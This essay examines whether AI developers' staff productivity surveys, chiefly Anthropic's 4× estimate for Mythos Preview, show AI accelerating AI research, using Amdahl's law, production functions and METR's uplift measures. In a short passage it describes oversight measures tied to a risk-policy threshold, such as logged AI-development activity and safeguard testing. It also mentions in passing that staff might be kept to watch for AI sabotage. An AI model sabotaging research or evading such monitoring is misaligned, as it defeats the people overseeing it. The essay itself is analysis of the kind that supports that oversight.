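# What AI developers' reports of staff productivity gains show about AI speeding up AI research

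## The argument from staff productivity to faster AI progress

Engineers and researchers at companies that develop large AI models use those models to write code, run experiments and check results, and the companies publish estimates of how much more their staff get done this way. These estimates may be a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development, as many readers think. But there are several steps between staff getting more done and AI progressing faster, and the gain can shrink at each one.

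The central case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a survey in which technical staff estimated that they were about 4× as productive with the model as they would be with no AI. In the same passage, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its overall progress by less than 2×, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. By November, the company had changed its answer on the doubling, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

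The two April statements are compatible because they concern different quantities. The 4× figure is a productivity uplift, the factor by which AI increases how much a worker gets done. The pace of progress is how fast the models improve, which depends on computing power as well as people's work. A researcher who writes the code for an experiment in a quarter of the time may still wait just as many days for the chips to run it.

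Reports of uplift use different units, which makes them easy to misread. A percentage gain is added to the original 100%, so a 100% gain is 2× and a 300% gain is 4×. If a task takes 75% less time, a worker can do 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 times as many such tasks, so a 75% time saving is also 4×, while a 20% saving is only 1.25×. Small differences between large time savings matter a great deal, since a 90% saving is 10× and a 95% saving is 20×.

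### How developers build a model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the company's use of its own models, divides building a model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

In practice the two alternate. A researcher has an idea, such as a different mix of training data or a change to the network's design, and someone writes the code for it. The team then trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares them. Ideas that help at small scale can fail at large scale, so the team puts the promising ones through bigger and more expensive tests. Finally, the developer combines the changes that still help in one very large training run, then trains the resulting model further to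 make it useful.

The developer uses some of its computing power ("compute") to test ideas, which is experiment compute, and some for the final training run. Progress comes from larger training runs, which depend mostly on how many chips the company can buy, and from better algorithms, which get the same performance out of less compute. When researchers work faster, they speed up the second of these. The research multiplier is the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic research. The overall progress multiplier is the factor by which AI speeds up the advance of capabilities as a whole, counting the gains from larger training runs, and it will normally be smaller than the research multiplier.

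Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote in the essay that it had not reached this point. Productivity figures are relevant to a weaker form of self-improvement, in which people stay in charge but each model helps them build the next one sooner, and that model then helps them more.

### The four links

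The argument from productivity to self-acceleration has four links.

1. *Staff report a gain.* The input is a question and each worker's impression of how the work would have gone without AI. The output is a number, such as 4×.
2. *The gain is real and of the right kind.* The input is the reported number. The output is the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to be as useful as they are with it. This quantity, the serial labour acceleration, will be lower than the reported number if people misjudge their own speed, or if much of the extra output is work that they would not have thought worth doing before.
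3. *The gain makes research faster.* The inputs are the serial labour acceleration and the available experiment compute. The output is the research multiplier and, once the growth of training runs is added in, the overall progress multiplier.
4. *Faster research yields models that raise the gain again.* The input is the faster pace of progress, and the output is a new model that gives staff a larger uplift than the last one did. For the loop to keep accelerating, the improvement has to outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

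Someone can accept the first three links and still reject the last, concluding that AI gives research a lasting boost in speed but no runaway acceleration. A bad survey weakens the argument from productivity, but the conclusion could still be true, and there are other ways to learn whether AI is speeding up research.

### Amdahl's law and production functions

Most of the dispute about how uplift turns into faster research is about bottlenecks, and a few standard formulas make it precise. The numbers in this part are invented for illustration.

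Suppose that coding takes up 60% of a researcher's week and that AI makes coding ten times as fast. The old week's work now needs 40% of a week for everything else and 6% for coding, so the researcher goes 1/0.46, or about 2.2 times, as fast. Instant coding would raise this only to 1/0.4 = 2.5×. In general, if AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

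times faster, and however large *s* becomes, the result cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It also works backwards: a true uplift of 4× on the whole job requires AI to speed up tasks that used to fill more than 75% of the time. Anthropic applies the law to its own organisation in *When AI builds itself*, where it reports that human code review became a new bottleneck once staff were producing more code. One weakness of the law is that it assumes a fixed list of tasks, whereas people with a new tool tend to change what they work on.

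Amdahl's law deals with tasks. To deal with labour and compute, economists use a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs. The simplest candidate here is the Cobb-Douglas function:

*R* = *A* · *L*^*α* · *C*^*β*

*R* is the pace of research, *L* is research labour, *C* is experiment compute and *A* is a constant. The exponent *α* is the elasticity of progress to labour, the percentage by which research speeds up when labour rises by one percent. If *α* = 0.3 and compute is fixed, an uplift equivalent to having four times as many staff speeds up research by a factor of 4^0.3, or about 1.5. Doubling the pace would take about ten times the labour.

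Under Cobb-Douglas, enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. Many people find this hard to believe of AI research, where an idea that nobody can afford to test is of little use. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") leaves the matter open:

*R* = *A* · [*a* · *L*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) · *C*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *a* is the weight on labour, and *ρ* fixes the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of its two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If *σ* is 0.5 and compute becomes 10% more expensive relative to labour, the firm raises its ratio of labour to compute by about 5%. When *σ* is 1, the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When *σ* is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much output can grow, however much of the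 other input is added.

With a labour weight of 0.3 and compute held fixed, three values of *σ* give these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed-up from 4× labour | Labour needed to double research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29× | no amount suffices; the ceiling is 1.43× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.52× | about 10× |
| 2 | 1.69× | about 5.7× |

The first row has a ceiling because it has the same form as Amdahl's law with *f* = 0.3. In all three rows, a 1% rise in labour initially speeds up research by 0.3%, so a researcher who measured only small changes could not tell them apart. The rows diverge when labour grows several times over, which is what reports of a large uplift describe.

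### The twofold threshold

Anthropic tracks self-acceleration because of a danger it described in the April system card as AI development accelerating AI development. It wanted a warning before progress became extremely fast. AI research is also a special case among the fields that AI might speed up, because rapid gains there could bring on dangerous capabilities in other areas, such as weapons development, faster than anyone could prepare for them.

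The warning is part of the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company counts its threshold for automated research as met in either of two situations. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", and this is the twofold threshold. It has two conditions:

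- Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The comparison is both with the rate that it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and with the fastest rate that it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", such that a continuation of the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration. A doubling that came from more staff or more chips would not count.

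Doubling the rate of progress takes more than doubling a year's gain, because progress compounds. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute grows 3× and algorithms become 3× as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 9×. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81×.

If compute still grows only 3× in this example, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27× in the year, or three ordinary years' worth, for overall progress to double. That requires a research multiplier of 3. With the Cobb-Douglas function and an exponent of 0.3, a research multiplier of 3 requires an uplift of about 39×. An uplift of 4× gives an overall progress multiplier of only about 1.26, so a company's staff could be four times as productive without its progress coming close to doubling. The 39× figure is close to Anthropic's April estimate that a doubling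 would need about ten times the uplift it observed. The match is weak evidence, though, because the system card doesn't state the elasticity that Anthropic used.

Anthropic has changed the wording of the threshold more than once. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the progress of capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and in April it settled on the progress of capabilities. The July revision addressed the case where AI makes research much faster but other sources of progress run out, so the total pace stays flat. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the flat trend might well continue. That decision is in tension with the April system card, in which Anthropic reasoned that if overall progress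 showed no acceleration, it could be reasonably sure that AI was causing none. In the flat case, AI would be causing a good deal of acceleration that the overall pace didn't show. The current threshold therefore requires a visible speed-up caused by AI, and a company could owe much of its pace to AI without crossing it.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the amended prospectus for the company's share sale, in which Anthropic says it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two positions are consistent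 because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it only expects.

Some outside observers thought the declaration came late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had reviewed Anthropic's August assessment of its own models. METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Four days before the declaration, Cotra (2026) concluded more firmly in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the policy and of a separate METR investigation.

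The most definite consequence of crossing the threshold is outside scrutiny. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must show a nearly complete version to at least one external reviewer and ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic is not obliged to stop when a model crosses the threshold.

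The policy also lists measures that Anthropic plans to have in place at this level:

- ambitious security research aimed at the best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI-development activity, which AI systems search for signs of trouble
- systematic assessments of how its models behave
- internal tests of its safeguards that find more weaknesses than its public bug bounty programme does.

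According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed its goal for internal safeguard testing on 6 October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. The Roadmap goals are public targets that Anthropic grades itself against but does not treat as hard commitments.

The policy requires Anthropic to delay development in only two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with comparable models can make that argument, it must match their level of protection and delay as needed to do so. Otherwise, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. The first version of the policy was stricter. According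 to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

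## What developers have reported about their own staff

Between August 2025 and March 2026, the average productivity uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from 1.5× to about 4×. Anthropic changed the question, the sample and the type of average over that period, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The respondents were also all rating their own employer's models.

| Date | Model | Respondents | What they estimated | Result | Main weakness |
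|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 132 engineers and researchers | How much more they got done in the same time | Average 1.5×; 14% of respondents above 2× | The scale stopped at "more than 100%" |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Productivity gain from the model | Median 2×, mean 2.5×, range 1.3× to 8× | Tiny sample |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Output over the past week, compared with no AI | About 4× | Quick guesses from volunteers |
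| By April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 staff | Whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer | 1 of 18 said it already could | Tiny sample; about ten minutes per person |

Anthropic relies on its staff's impressions partly because its tests have become too easy for its models. It used to give each new model a set of research tasks, such as making the code that trains a small model run faster, and it treated failure as evidence that the model was far from speeding up research dramatically. Mythos Preview and the models just before it did so well on these tasks that Anthropic no longer uses the results to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. It now relies more on trends in capability and on reports from internal users, which it described as "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

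### The August 2025 workplace study

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, when it made them 20% more productive.

These numbers come from Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which asked "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" and offered eight answers. The lowest was "I get less done than before", followed by "no significant change", five bands that were each 20 percentage points wide, and "I get >100% more done in the same time".

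The average is hard to interpret because the top answer was open-ended. Someone working at 2.1× and someone working at 10× would both have chosen it, and 14% of respondents did. If Anthropic had counted each of them as a gain of 300% instead of 100%, the average would have been 28 percentage points higher. Respondents also could not answer 4×, so some of the rise between this survey and the one in March 2026 could come from the change of scale.

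The comparison with the previous year has problems too. Respondents gave both figures in one sitting, so the earlier figure depends on their memory of how they worked a year before. The question about the past also asked about "Claude/other AI tools", while the question about the present covered only Claude.

The questionnaire also didn't define "getting more done". Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude, including interactive dashboards, extra documentation and small tools that nobody would have had time to build. If Claude was involved in 59% of all their work, about 16% of respondents' work was new in this sense. Respondents who counted this new work as a productivity gain would have given a higher answer than those who didn't.

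Staff also reported that, with Claude, they spent slightly less time on almost every type of task and their output rose by more. The gains were smallest for design and planning, which they tended to do themselves. Although time spent fell on average, some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude. Most of them said this was because they had to debug and clean up Claude's code, or understand code they hadn't written. Others said that Claude let them keep working on tasks they would once have abandoned.

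Anthropic could not tell what its staff did with the time they saved. They may have spent it on more engineering, on reviewing Claude's output, or on something other than work. The saved time speeds up research only if at least some of it goes back into research.

The sample probably favoured people with strong views about Claude. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in several Slack channels and another 64 by messaging 207 people across 20 teams. The first question asked for the respondent's name, and Anthropic acknowledged that this may have led employees to flatter its product. The company also had one figure that didn't depend on opinion, a 67% rise in merged code changes per engineer, which it took as rough support for the survey.

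### Small surveys in the system cards

Anthropic has published most of its other staff surveys in system cards, where it uses them to judge how close a model is to automating research. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an "Internal model use survey" alongside tests of coding and AI research.

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. They estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. As multiples, the range is 1.3× to 8×, the mean is about 2.5× and the median is 2×.

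One respondent could account for much of the gap between that mean and that median. If only one person reported a gain of 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%, and that one answer raised the mean from 2.15× to 2.5×. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers, and it suggests that a typical respondent thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. But a sample of 16 is too small to give a reliable picture of a whole company, and the respondents' estimates for the same model differed by up to a factor of six.

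### The March 2026 poll on Mythos Preview

Anthropic first gave its staff Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and polled them about it in March, after at most five weeks of use. Anthropic has since described the poll three times, with different degrees of confidence.

The first and shortest account was in the model's system card on 7 April. Anthropic wrote that the 4× figure was a geometric mean and that the answers varied widely. It took the result seriously and found it consistent with its own experience of the model. It did not say how many people responded or what they were asked.

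Nine days later, Anthropic filled in the details in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. This was a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so the company did not survey its staff about it separately and instead explained the earlier poll. The wording is available in an unofficial Chinese translation, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026). Put back into English, the question was roughly how much AI systems had sped up the respondent's output over the past week, compared with having no access to models. People picked the closest of eight answers:

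- 1× (no gain)
- 1.25×
- 1.5×
- 2×
- 3×
- 5×
- 10×
- 20× or more.

Respondents were told, through an example in the question, to count the extra output on core team projects they would have done with or without AI. They were also told that a quick estimate was fine and that they should skip the question if they had not used Mythos Preview in a meaningful way.

This question was clearer than the one from 2025. It covered a specific week, stated the comparison and was worded to exclude work that people took on only because AI had made it easy. The scale also had room for large gains, but it had no option below 1×, so staff could not report that AI had slowed them down, as some had said of individual tasks in 2025.

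The 130 people who answered were volunteers who responded to an informal Slack poll, and the instruction to skip the question removed anyone who had little use for the model. How much this skews the result depends on how much AI helped the people who didn't answer. If there were another 130 such researchers and AI made them only 1.5× as productive, the geometric mean for all 260 would be √(4 × 1.5), or about 2.4×, compared with 4× for the respondents alone. Anthropic has not published anything that would show whether the real gap was this large.

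Anthropic was more guarded in the Opus 4.7 card than it had been nine days earlier. It thought the poll had some value for tracking change over time, but it was highly uncertain about the number itself. It did not expect quick answers to such a question to be reliable, especially because many employees were doing different kinds of work than they had when models were weaker. A researcher who now spends the day directing several AI agents has to imagine doing a rather different job to estimate how productive they would be without the agents.

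The third account, in *When AI builds itself* from June, describes the respondents as employees from across Anthropic's research teams and gives a median result of around 4×, on "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower", but did not say by how much. It expected this because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their own biases or about the definition in the question, and because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic still found the overall claim plausible, and believed that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

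The change from a geometric mean to a median can alter the headline figure even when the answers stay the same. A geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* answers. It suits multiples because a few very large answers affect it less than they affect an ordinary mean. If nine people answer 2× and one answers 20×, the ordinary mean is 3.8×, the geometric mean is about 2.5× and the median is 2×, so the highest of these averages is nearly double the lowest.

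The median of 4× is also odd because 4× was not one of the poll's choices. With 130 answers, the median is halfway between the 65th and 66th in order, so it can equal 4× only if the 65th was 3× and the 66th was 5×. That could have happened, or Anthropic could have mistakenly called its geometric mean a median. If so, the typical respondent may have answered 3× or 5×, and only the full distribution would show which.

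The 4× figure compares working with Mythos Preview to working with no AI at all, so much of the gain could have come with models that staff already had. Dividing it by the mean of 2.5× for Opus 4.6 gives only a rough estimate, that Mythos Preview made staff 1.6 times as productive as Opus 4.6 did, because the 4× is a geometric mean from 130 volunteers and the 2.5× is an ordinary mean from 16 people. The March poll offered a better comparison because it also asked for an estimate for Opus 4.6 relative to having no tools, but Anthropic reported an average only for Mythos Preview.

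### Claims about single projects

Staff have reported much larger gains on particular tasks. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem, and Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimated that this would normally take two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, that is a speed-up of 8× to 12×.

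In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it would be misleading to say that Claude saved the company four years. The March poll was meant to exclude projects like this one.

One employee wrote that people now come up with the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain on that part of the job makes the whole job four times as fast only if that part used to take up about 83% of the time. This may be true of someone who mostly runs experiments, but it is less likely for a senior researcher who spends much of the week in meetings or deciding what to try next.

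In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that the contributions were real but "smaller or differently shaped" than people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full history of the project made it hard to assign credit. Anthropic cautioned that it had looked mainly at positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that people underrated.

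These checks are also relevant to the March poll, because staff gave their estimates during roughly the same period, when they were still getting to know the model and at least some of them were overestimating what it had done. But the checks covered research contributions rather than time saved on ordinary work, so they don't show how far off the 4× figure is.

### Whether the model could replace a researcher

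Anthropic ran a separate survey of 18 people on Mythos Preview's strengths and limitations. It asked how the model compared with an "L4", Anthropic's term for an entry-level member of its technical staff, and did not ask about productivity. Both surveys appear in the Opus 4.7 card, but the sample size of 18 applies only to this one.

Anthropic asked respondents about a list of abilities, such as managing a week-long ambiguous task, checking work properly and understanding the organisation's priorities. For each, they said whether the model already had the ability, would probably have it after three months of work on its scaffolding (the software around a model, such as its tools and prompts), or probably would not. Anthropic says it asked about scaffolding so that people wouldn't mistake an easily fixed problem for a basic limit of the model.

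The final item was full replacement, meaning that Anthropic should stop hiring at that level except perhaps to watch for sabotage. One of the 18 respondents thought the model had already reached that point, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so within three months. Roughly two-thirds thought it could already handle a day-long task by itself, or a clearly defined week-long task with some guidance. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that full replacement is an extremely high bar and that respondents were almost evenly split on week-long ambiguous tasks.

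Anthropic suspected that even these modest numbers were too high. After the previous model's survey, it discussed the questions with respondents and the numbers fell, but it didn't hold those discussions this time. It asked respondents to spend only about ten minutes each, and none had training in forecasting.

A large uplift is compatible with these answers. An assistant who does a day's coding in an hour can multiply a researcher's output and still need someone to choose the task and catch the mistakes. The main weaknesses respondents reported were of this kind, including poor taste, weak verification and trouble following instructions. In one session Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview wrote a technical tutorial in which the user kept finding errors, even after asking twice for a fact-check. The time people spend on such corrections should lower their estimate of the uplift, if they remember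 to subtract it.

Anthropic decided in April that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold, mainly because the model did not seem close to substituting for its researchers and engineers, particularly senior ones. It gave this more weight than the 4× figure. One official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, judged how close the model was to substituting for staff by talking to employees and observing their work. In its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic similarly judged the model to be well below its human engineers at AI research and development.

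### Executives' estimates

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 13 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower figure than his staff had. His rough personal view was that coding models were providing a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

Amodei's two dates match those of two staff surveys. In August 2025, when he put the total speed-up at about 5%, staff reported an average productivity gain of 50%. In February 2026, he put it at 15–20%, and the median gain in the Opus 4.6 survey was 100%. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because he seems to have meant the effect on the company's work as a whole, while the surveys asked about individual workers.

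By a rough calculation, this difference explains part of the gap. With the Cobb-Douglas function and the illustrative exponent of 0.3, an uplift of 1.5× speeds up research by about 13%, and an uplift of 2× by about 23%. Amodei's figures are lower in both cases, though only slightly in February. He may have thought that staff were overestimating their gains, or that research depends less on labour than the example assumes. He may also have been thinking of overall progress, where the effect would be smaller.

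Amodei's interview came out eleven days before Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, so his estimate does not contradict the 4× that they reported in March. The closest Anthropic has come to a similar estimate for Mythos Preview is its April statement that AI was speeding up overall progress by less than 2×. That statement is consistent with a speed-up no larger than the one Amodei described in February, and also with one five times as large.

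## The different quantities called uplift

Someone who says that AI has made them four times as productive could mean several things. Anthropic did not define productivity uplift when it first published the 4× figure, and a few sentences later it referred to uplift "on individual tasks".

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at the nonprofit Redwood Research, set out four possible meanings in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

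- *Serial labour acceleration.* This is how many times as fast all staff would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, to be as useful without AI as they are with it.
- *Parallel labour acceleration.* This is how many times as many people the company would need instead, with the same mix of skills and knowledge as its present staff, to do as well without AI.
- *Current work acceleration.* This is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
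- *Share of work done by AI.* One example is the percentage of code that AI wrote, which Anthropic put at more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026.

### One team, four numbers

A hypothetical team of ten researchers works a combined 400 hours a week and produces only documents and code changes. A document takes one hour with or without AI. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the team's week is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so a week spent only on code has no value. The time costs and the formula come from METR, which uses them for a single software engineer.

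With this formula, the team does best by splitting its hours evenly between the two kinds of work, however long each document or code change takes. Without AI, it produces 200 documents and 40 code changes, worth √(200 × 40), or about 89. With AI, it produces 200 documents and 200 code changes, worth 200. The value of its work rises by a factor of 2.24.

To match this without AI, everyone would have to work 2.24 times as fast, so the serial labour acceleration is 2.24×.

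The parallel figure depends on how well extra people work together. Suppose the team's value grows only with the square root of its headcount, because people duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. The team would then need five times as many people to produce 2.24 times the value, since √5 is about 2.24.

Redoing last week's work without AI would take 200 hours for the documents and 1,000 for the code. That is 1,200 hours instead of 400, so the current work acceleration is 3×.

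Finally, suppose AI wrote 90% of the lines in those code changes. Someone might conclude that people now do only a tenth of the work and call this a tenfold gain.

| Quantity | Figure for the same week |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | 2.24× |
| Parallel labour acceleration | 5× |
| Current work acceleration | 3× |
| Share of code written by AI | 90%, which someone might read as 10× |

Greenblatt considers the share of work the hardest of these to convert into anything useful. People may spend much of their time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do, and it is unclear whether to count that as the person's work or the AI's.

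Extra people are worth less than extra speed because some steps have to happen in order. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives the example of a project to make a robot factory more efficient. However many engineers join, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because each improvement has to be found, put in place and tested, probably over several rounds. A researcher who works at double speed finishes their part of each round in half the time, while a second researcher can help only with work that doesn't depend on the results of the last round.

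A commenter on the Redwood Research post thought that current work acceleration and the share of work done by AI were relatively useless, because both ignore how AI changes the work a company does. The commenter preferred the two kinds of labour acceleration but pointed out that even these compare different work. For example, the invented team working without AI at 2.24 times its normal speed would produce 447 documents and 89 code changes, which is as valuable as the 200 of each that it produces with AI. Someone who counted only code changes would think the team was far more productive with AI.

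Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview produced a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55×, or about 1.75× for research engineering alone. He thought that well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would also give estimates closer to 1.5× than to 4×. If he came to believe that the serial figure was 4×, he would shorten his median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years away to about 1.3 years. He would not draw the same conclusion if he learned only that employees would take four times as long to do their current tasks without AI.

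### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People who get AI change how they spend their time, so the time that AI saves them depends on which list of tasks one looks at. METR separates three measures:

- *Uplift on old tasks* is how many times faster people could do the mix of tasks they did before AI was available.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is how many times longer the mix they choose now would take without AI.
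- *Value uplift* is the factor by which the value of their work rises, allowing for the change in tasks.

METR argues that, under some simplifying assumptions, these always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

The invented team used to produce 200 documents and 40 code changes. That work took 400 hours without AI and would take 240 with it, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.67×. The team now produces 200 documents and 200 code changes, which takes 400 hours with AI and would take 1,200 without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 3×. The value uplift is 2.24×. The three ratios are the same for METR's single engineer, who goes from producing 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change in an eight-hour day to producing 4 of each.

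Two of these measures match quantities on Greenblatt's list. Uplift on new tasks is the current work acceleration. Value uplift equals the serial labour acceleration in this example, because working 2.24 times as fast is like having 2.24 times as many hours. Uplift on old tasks, which isn't on his list, is Amdahl's law applied to the old week. Half of the old hours went on coding, which AI makes five times as fast, so the whole week's work gets done 1/(0.5 + 0.5/5), or 1.67, times as fast.

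Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, METR's companion note on the mathematics, define the measures for any number of tasks. Here *t* is the time each task takes, *x* is how many of each task a person completes and *u* is the value of the result. The superscript 0 means without AI, 1 means with it, and the sums run over all tasks:

- uplift on old tasks = Σ *t*⁰*x*⁰ / Σ *t*¹*x*⁰
- uplift on new tasks = Σ *t*⁰*x*¹ / Σ *t*¹*x*¹
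- value uplift = *u*(*x*¹) / *u*(*x*⁰)

The inequality holds because the team could have kept its old mix of tasks after it got AI. It would have finished those tasks in 240 hours and could have spent the other 160 on more of the same, producing 1.67 times as much of everything and so 1.67 times the value. Since the team chose a different mix, that mix must be worth at least as much, so the value uplift is at least 1.67×.

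The upper limit comes from applying the same argument to the time before AI. Without AI, the new mix would have taken 1,200 hours, so in 400 hours the team could have done a third of it, for a third of its value. The team preferred its old mix, so the old mix must have been worth at least that much. The value of the team's work therefore can't have more than tripled.

METR traces the result to the economist Konüs's 1924 work on the cost of living. When prices fall, an estimate based on a shopper's old basket of goods understates the benefit, because it leaves out the chance to buy more of what has become cheap. An estimate based on the new basket overstates the benefit, because the shopper would never have bought those goods at the old prices. METR's version uses hours instead of money.

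The two limits are close together when AI only slightly changes how long tasks take relative to each other. In a milder example from METR, AI doubles the speed of making code changes, and the uplift is 1.33× on old tasks and 1.5× on new ones. The limits move further apart as AI gets much better at some tasks and stays the same at others, which is roughly what has happened with coding.

### When the inequality fails

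The argument assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. METR lists several reasons they may not. People act on the speed-up they think they get, which may be wrong. They may use AI on a task to learn how it works, expecting the benefit later. It is also hard for employers to give people the right incentives. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, adds three more reasons: convenience, company policy and the fact that coding with AI is often more fun than coding used to be.

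This can break the inequality even when everyone measures time correctly. Suppose the invented team enjoys coding with AI so much that it spends 360 of its 400 hours on it. It now produces 40 documents and 360 code changes, which would have taken 1,840 hours without AI, so its uplift on new tasks rises to 4.6×. The value of its week is √(40 × 360), or 120, which is a value uplift of only 1.34×, below the supposed minimum of 1.67×.

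The other main assumption is that doing twice as much of every task produces twice as much value (in mathematical terms, value is homogeneous of degree one in the amount of work). Research may well have diminishing returns. If value grew only with the square root of the amount of work, the team's value would rise by about 1.5×, which is again below the uplift on old tasks.

In this case the inequality holds if we measure value in hours, by how many times as many hours the team would have needed without AI to produce work of the same value. That multiple is still 2.24. This is also the version that matters for serial labour acceleration, because a company indifferent between AI and faster staff is comparing what each would produce.

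### Cadillac tasks

The gap between time saved and value gained is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. The value gained from these tasks is much smaller than the time saved. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares AI to a discount that lowers the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, without making other cars cheaper. A buyer who would otherwise have bought the Toyota may take the Cadillac and be somewhat better off, but by less than the difference between the original prices.

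Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day getting a chatbot to do literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours, a speed-up of roughly 100×. If the reviews count as eight hours of work, he now does 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, which doubles his productivity. But the reviews are worth much less to him than eight extra working hours would be, because he wouldn't have spent a whole day on them without AI.

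Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began making personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Earlier tools had also reduced the effort, but not enough for him to bother. Each app saved him months of work in one sense, but he had made almost none before, which is good evidence that the apps weren't worth much to him. Cunningham and Whitfill show that in cases like this, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

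Cadillac tasks are also common in research. Kwa lists code that people at METR have generated but would not have written by hand, including a diagram of all the dependencies between tasks in a project and a web page for following long runs of AI agents. One person redid a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

Such code still has some value. Kwa argues that most people at METR get a speed-up of less than 25× on it. Someone who spends an hour with AI on code that would have taken 25 hours by hand presumably thinks the code is worth at least an hour of their ordinary work. Each of the 25 hours "saved" is then worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of an ordinary hour. This minimum again assumes that people spend their time sensibly.

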